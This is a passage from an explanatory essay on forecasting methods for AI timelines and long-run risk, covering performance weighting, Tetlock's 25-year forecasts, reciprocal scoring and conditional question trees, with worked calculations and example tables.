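If Irene gives human-level AI a 30% chance by 2035 and Omar gives it 70%, equal weights produce a forecast of 50% and Cooke's weights produce 45%. But if just one of the scores below 40 had been slightly above 40, Omar's calibration score would have tripled to 0.31, raising his weight to 66% and the combined forecast to 56%. The earlier sample-size calculations suggest that ten questions are too few to measure calibration well, and multiplying by the calibration score turns this noise into large changes in weight.

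Weights will look good on the questions used to set them, so analysts usually cross-validate by scoring the combined forecast on test questions they held back. In these tests, Cooke's weights have usually beaten equal weights, but by a smaller margin than on the questions used to set them, and critics have found the advantage less certain.

Test questions that resemble the real question are easy to find for a study of how often a type of valve fails. For AI timelines, the analyst would have to ask about benchmark scores, chip prices or company revenue, and assume that people who answer these questions well are also good at forecasting human-level AI. None of the surveys or models described so far uses Cooke's weights.

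### Do good short-run forecasters hold different long-run views?

People with a good record on short questions tend to do well on further short questions. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* covers 743 participants in the Good Judgment Project's first two years and finds that forecasting skill was surprisingly consistent over time. The superforecasters did even better in their second year than in their first, although one would expect some of their luck to run out. Selection wasn't the only cause of their success, because they had also joined elite teams and updated each forecast far more often than others did.

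The Forecasting Research Institute used data from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to check whether short-run accuracy was related to much longer forecasts. It sorted participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 settled questions and compared the groups' estimates of various risks to humanity by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

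Accurate and inaccurate short-run forecasters held similar views about 2100, so their records don't help us choose between those views. Short-run skill may still be useful for long forecasts, since accurate forecasters could have better reasons for their views. It will be a long time before anyone knows whose estimates were best.

Noise could also have hidden a real correlation. Suppose that the correlation between true skill and beliefs about risk is 0.3, but only a quarter of the variation in measured accuracy reflects skill. The correlation that researchers can expect to observe is then

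0.3 × √0.25 = 0.15.

With 169 people, the standard error is about 0.08, so a study would miss a correlation of this size about half the time. The figure of a quarter is invented, but participants' scores on 38 questions, some about hydrogen and carbon capture, are probably a very noisy measure of their skill at forecasting AI.

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters about long-run threats, especially AI, and four months of discussion didn't bring the two groups' views much closer. The record on AI slightly favours the specialists, who were less surprised by AI progress, though only on four closely related questions.

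Beliefs about risk also differ from timeline forecasts, since someone can expect human-level AI in 2030 and consider it safe, or expect it in 2090 and consider it deadly. The AI 2025 survey is more relevant here. People with short timelines did no better in it than the rest, but it covered only one year.

The tournament included one question that will test a timeline directly. It asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If he does, the result will favor the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favor the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to 1. The other questions that resolve in 2030 will show whether people who forecast accurately five to eight years ahead have different views of the distant future.

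### Forecasts that took 25 years to settle

In his research on political forecasting, Philip Tetlock also asked some experts for much longer-range forecasts in 1988 and 1997, which he could score by 2022. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) reports how well specialists and generalists predicted which countries would openly become nuclear powers, and which would see their borders change, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The table combines the three periods and adds skill scores, which compare each group with a constant forecast.

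| Forecasts | Specialists' Brier score | Generalists' Brier score | Specialists' skill score | Generalists' skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 | 56% | 25% |
| Border changes | 0.097 | 0.092 | 24% | 28% |

Nuclear specialists forecast proliferation much better than generalists did, and not because they predicted it everywhere. When they gave a country more than a 50% chance of proliferating, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for generalists. Specialists in border disputes had no advantage over generalists. Accuracy also fell about 2.5 times faster for borders than for nuclear weapons as the time horizon lengthened.

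These results disprove the claim that nobody can forecast anything 25 years ahead. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* measures discrimination in the same data as the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to a randomly chosen one that didn't. For nuclear forecasts 25 years ahead, that chance was 97% for specialists and 89% for generalists. These figures are so high that the questions were probably easy, the forecasters unusually gifted, or both.

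Tetlock and his co-authors deliberately chose things that change slowly, and say that asking easy questions in a calm period of history biased the results. The sample was also small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997. The forecasters had about a minute per country and could only answer in steps of ten percentage points, so 65% of their answers were zero.

The forecasts for different periods also overlap. Pakistan's 1998 nuclear tests made it a correct answer for the 5-, 10- and 25-year forecasts from 1997. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status, so anyone who had picked those three looked skilled at long-range forecasting. The study is therefore weak evidence that a good five-year record predicts a good 25-year record. It also classified people by profession rather than by past accuracy. However, specialists had an early advantage on the same topic where accuracy lasted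 longer.

Tetlock and colleagues also checked whether the long forecasts followed logically from the short ones. If the chance of an event is f in each period and the periods are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in T periods is

1 − (1 − f)ᵀ.

A constant 10% chance every five years compounds to 41% over 25 years. People who started at 10% or more usually raised their probability too little for later dates, and nuclear specialists came closest to this constant-rate formula. AI forecasters can check their estimates against the formula, but the chance of human-level AI doesn't have to be the same every year. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median chance of high-level machine intelligence rose from 10% within 10 years to 50% within 40. A constant rate would have given 34% within 40 years, so these researchers seem to expect the yearly chance to increase.

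The study includes a warning that a rare event can reverse which forecasters score better. In 1997, nuclear specialists gave nuclear war an 11% chance within 25 years and generalists gave it 18%. There was no war, so the specialists scored better. If one had broken out before 2007, their average logarithmic penalty would have been 3.21, compared with 2.63 for generalists. Similarly, someone who expects human-level AI late will score well while it hasn't arrived, but could fall behind if it arrives early.

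In 2019, Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* reviewed past exercises in forecasting ten or more years ahead and concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from them. Some forecasts were precise enough to check, such as one from 1980 that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000. Many were too vague, such as a 1964 prediction that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, which did not define "reliable". Forecasters seldom stated probabilities, and there were usually no forecasts from a simple rule or a comparison group to show how hard the questions were.

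Open Philanthropy also looked at how the accuracy of Good Judgment Project forecasts changed with the time left before a question closed. At about 375 days, ordinary forecasters were hardly better than chance, while superforecasters were much better than chance and about as accurate as they were at 125 days. This is compatible with accuracy declining slowly over longer periods, but a pattern seen over one year is weak evidence about forecasts made twenty years ahead.

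### Scoring forecasters by how well they predict one another

If nobody can wait for the outcome, an organizer can use reciprocal scoring, which gives the largest reward to the forecaster who best predicts what other skilled forecasters will say. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains why this could produce honest answers. If several teams can't coordinate and each expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural choice for all of them.

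Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested the method on questions whose answers would become known. They randomly assigned some forecasters to reciprocal scoring and others to a proper scoring rule based on the real outcomes. The two groups were equally accurate, and both beat a control group. This is encouraging because the reciprocal scoring group was not rewarded for being right. However, the test needed questions that could be settled, and people may find it much easier to agree on the answers to those than on the date of human-level AI.

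The obvious weakness of reciprocal scoring is that it rewards forecasters for sharing each other's mistakes. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A superforecaster who privately believed 20%, but knew her colleagues well, would have maximised her reciprocal score by answering 2.3%. Once AI succeeded, her answer would have had a Brier penalty of 0.95, compared with 0.64 for her private belief. The method therefore encourages people with unusual knowledge to withhold it.

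Organizers can reduce this problem by mixing forecasters with different views and letting them exchange arguments first. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose using reciprocal scoring to supplement ordinary accuracy scores and to judge which questions and explanations are most useful. They accept that the gains in knowledge may be modest and limited to the next one to five years.

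### Choosing the near events that matter most

Forecasters can also keep the original outcome and look for earlier events that would change their minds about it. The Forecasting Research Institute has developed a method for this called conditional trees. Forecasters start with a distant question, propose events that could happen much sooner, and estimate how likely each one is. For each event, they then estimate the probability of the distant outcome if the event happens and if it doesn't. Adding later events to each branch produces a tree.

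One way to compare candidate events is by the average squared change they would cause in the long forecast:

value = c × (p₁ − p)² + (1 − c) × (p₀ − p)²,

where p is today's long-run probability, c is the chance of the near event, and p₁ and p₀ are the long-run probabilities if it does and doesn't happen. This is also how much the forecaster expects the answer to lower her Brier penalty on the long question. In the next table, she gives human-level AI a 40% chance by 2040 and considers three invented events for 2028.

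| Event by the end of 2028 | Chance | 2040 forecast if yes | 2040 forecast if no | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI runs a company's experiments for a month unaided | 20% | 70% | 32.5% | 0.0225 |
| A new benchmark record | 50% | 42% | 38% | 0.0004 |
| AI makes a Nobel-level discovery without human help | 1% | 95% | 39.4% | 0.0031 |

The first question is worth 56 times as much as the benchmark record, although an organizer would probably find the benchmark easier to score. The discovery would change her mind the most, but it is so unlikely that she expects to learn little from asking about it. Even the best of the three questions would reduce her expected Brier penalty only from 0.24 to about 0.22.

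The Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 people who disagreed about AI to search together for questions that would resolve by 2030 and that they expected to change their beliefs the most. The participants included a concerned group, which predicted a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and a skeptical group, which predicted 0.12%.

To move from the skeptics' 0.12% to the concerned group's 20%, a skeptic would need evidence favoring the concerned view by a factor of about 208, since the odds would have to rise from about 1 to 832 to 1 to 4. If each result favored that view by 3 to 1, she would need almost five independent results. Resolving any single question, however well the participants choose it, will therefore probably leave most of the disagreement in place.

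The value of a question also depends on conditional probabilities that nobody has tested. People may be wrong about how strongly a near event is connected to the distant one, or about how they would react to it. A skeptic who says she will raise her forecast from 10% to 40% if AI passes some test may decide afterwards that the test was too easy. When the questions resolve in 2030, researchers can at least compare how far people move with how far they said they would, if everyone has recorded both conditional forecasts in advance. Anyone who moves much less than she predicted would then have to explain what she had left out.
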